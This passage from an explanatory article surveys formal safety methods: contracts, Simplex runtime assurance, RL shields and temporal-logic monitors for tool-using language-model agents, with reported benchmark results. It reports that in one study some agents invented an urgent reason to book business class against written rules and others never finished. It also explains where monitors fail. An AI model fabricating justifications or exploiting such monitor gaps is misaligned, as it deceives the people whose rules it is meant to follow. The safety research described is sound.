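Together these give the same 0.5 s delay as before, so the car stops at least 2.5 m from the pedestrian. But suppose the brake manufacturer measures its 0.4 s from when the command arrives, and the car's data network takes 0.1 s to deliver it. Every component still meets its contract, but the car stops only 1 m away. The method therefore depends on correct interfaces between components. Leahy and colleagues point out that perception, decisions and physical actions each have their own semantics, and that reasoning across these boundaries is difficult even when each part can be verified separately.

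Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose each of two cars guarantees to stay in its lane at the next step if the other has stayed in its lane so far. If both start in their lanes, neither can be the first to leave, so the circular proof is valid. A circular proof may not be valid for liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. If two cars meet at a narrow bridge and each guarantees to cross eventually if the other does, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts.

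Splitting the proof also doesn't help when a single component is too hard to verify on its own. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer make this point about abstractions of subsystems, and a large neural network inside the car raises the same problem. Manganaris and colleagues report some recent work on contracts between robots, but none that applies such contracts to learned policies at the scale that practical use requires.

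### A verified controller in reserve

*Runtime assurance* lets an unverified controller operate the system while a simple, verified one is available to take over. Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. One of his examples was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

The switch must happen while the backup can still keep the system safe. Suppose a monitor checks the car every 0.1 s, the main controller can accelerate by at most 2 m/s², and the backup needs 0.5 s before it brakes at 7.5 m/s². At 15 m/s, the car could travel 1.51 m and reach 15.2 m/s before the next check. The monitor may leave the main controller in charge only if the gap is at least

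1.51 + 0.5 × 15.2 + 15.2² / 15 + 2 ≈ 26.5 m.

The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so it applies to a network of any size. But the backup may take over even when the main controller would have braked in time. A backup that only brakes also wouldn't work for an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air.

The switch also requires an accurate gap measurement. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, notes that runtime monitors lack ground truth, so a monitor that relies on the camera will not switch if the camera misses the pedestrian.

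### Shields

In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with shields, which block unsafe actions before they happen. A shield sometimes has to act well before a violation. Suppose a robot uses one unit of battery per step and must never run out of battery away from its charger. It is three steps from the charger with four units left. Another step away would leave it four steps from the charger with three units. It would not have violated the rule yet, but it could no longer get back.

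To find such states, a program solves a game like the one in synthesis:

1. Mark every state that violates the requirement.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are no new states to mark.

The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. With 100 positions and 100 battery levels, the game has only 10,000 states to check because it leaves out the robot's camera and neural network. The shield may still allow an unsafe action if the model of battery use is wrong, and it doesn't ensure that the robot makes progress.

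### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Recent experiments apply this idea to language models that can call software tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. *AgentLTL* (2026) criticises existing guardrails for these agents because they do little temporal reasoning over several steps. A rule such as "confirm the customer's identity before showing an order" depends on earlier actions, so a filter that checks each call separately can't enforce it.

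Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which translates such rules into first-order logic. Whenever the model proposes a call, an SMT solver determines whether the calls so far, followed by the new one, can still be continued without breaking a rule. If not, Agent-C makes the model generate another call, and after too many failures it returns an error. They tested it on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline:

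| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The perfect conformance is unsurprising, because Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the trace within the rules, provided no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. The utility results are more informative, since they show that blocking calls did not stop the agents from finishing their tasks. But utility counts only tasks completed within the rules, which may explain part of the increase.

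The theorem covers the trace but not the language model, and without the filter Claude Sonnet 4.5 goes back to 77.4 per cent. Such an expressive language is practical here because the solver checks one list of calls at a time rather than everything a huge network might do.

Blocking can also leave an agent stuck. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) describe agents that had to book business trips under written rules. Some invented an urgent reason to book business class, and others never booked anything. The paper's shield turns the rules into LTL formulas over finite traces, and the formulas into a game between the agent and its tools. One formula forbids booking until the agent has checked the distance for that route. Another requires a successful booking before the agent finishes, so the shield blocks the "done" action until then and suggests a call that makes progress. Language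 models write the formulas and test them on example traces, but Anand and colleagues acknowledge that passing these tests doesn't prove the formulas capture every requirement. The shield also relies on another language model to translate the task and the tools' replies into predicates while the agent runs.

A rich rule language is of little use if the trace lacks the facts the rules mention. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of MTL with variables for data such as payees. It tests five general rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Each rule requires an earlier approval for some kind of risky action. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. The recordings contain no approvals, because the user sends only one message at the start,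 so every risky action broke a rule. A simple keyword filter would have given the same results.

A more specific rule did better on the banking tasks:

□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆ known(p)),

where ◆ means "at some earlier step". It allows transfers only to payees that have already appeared in the account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless runs, although there were only 25 such runs, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70 per cent. Kekatos and colleagues could not test rules with deadlines on the recordings, which have no timestamps.

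On another benchmark, R-Judge, the general rules flagged only 23.6 per cent of unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved what the agent wrote, such as private information or dangerous advice, and rules about the order of tool calls can't detect that.
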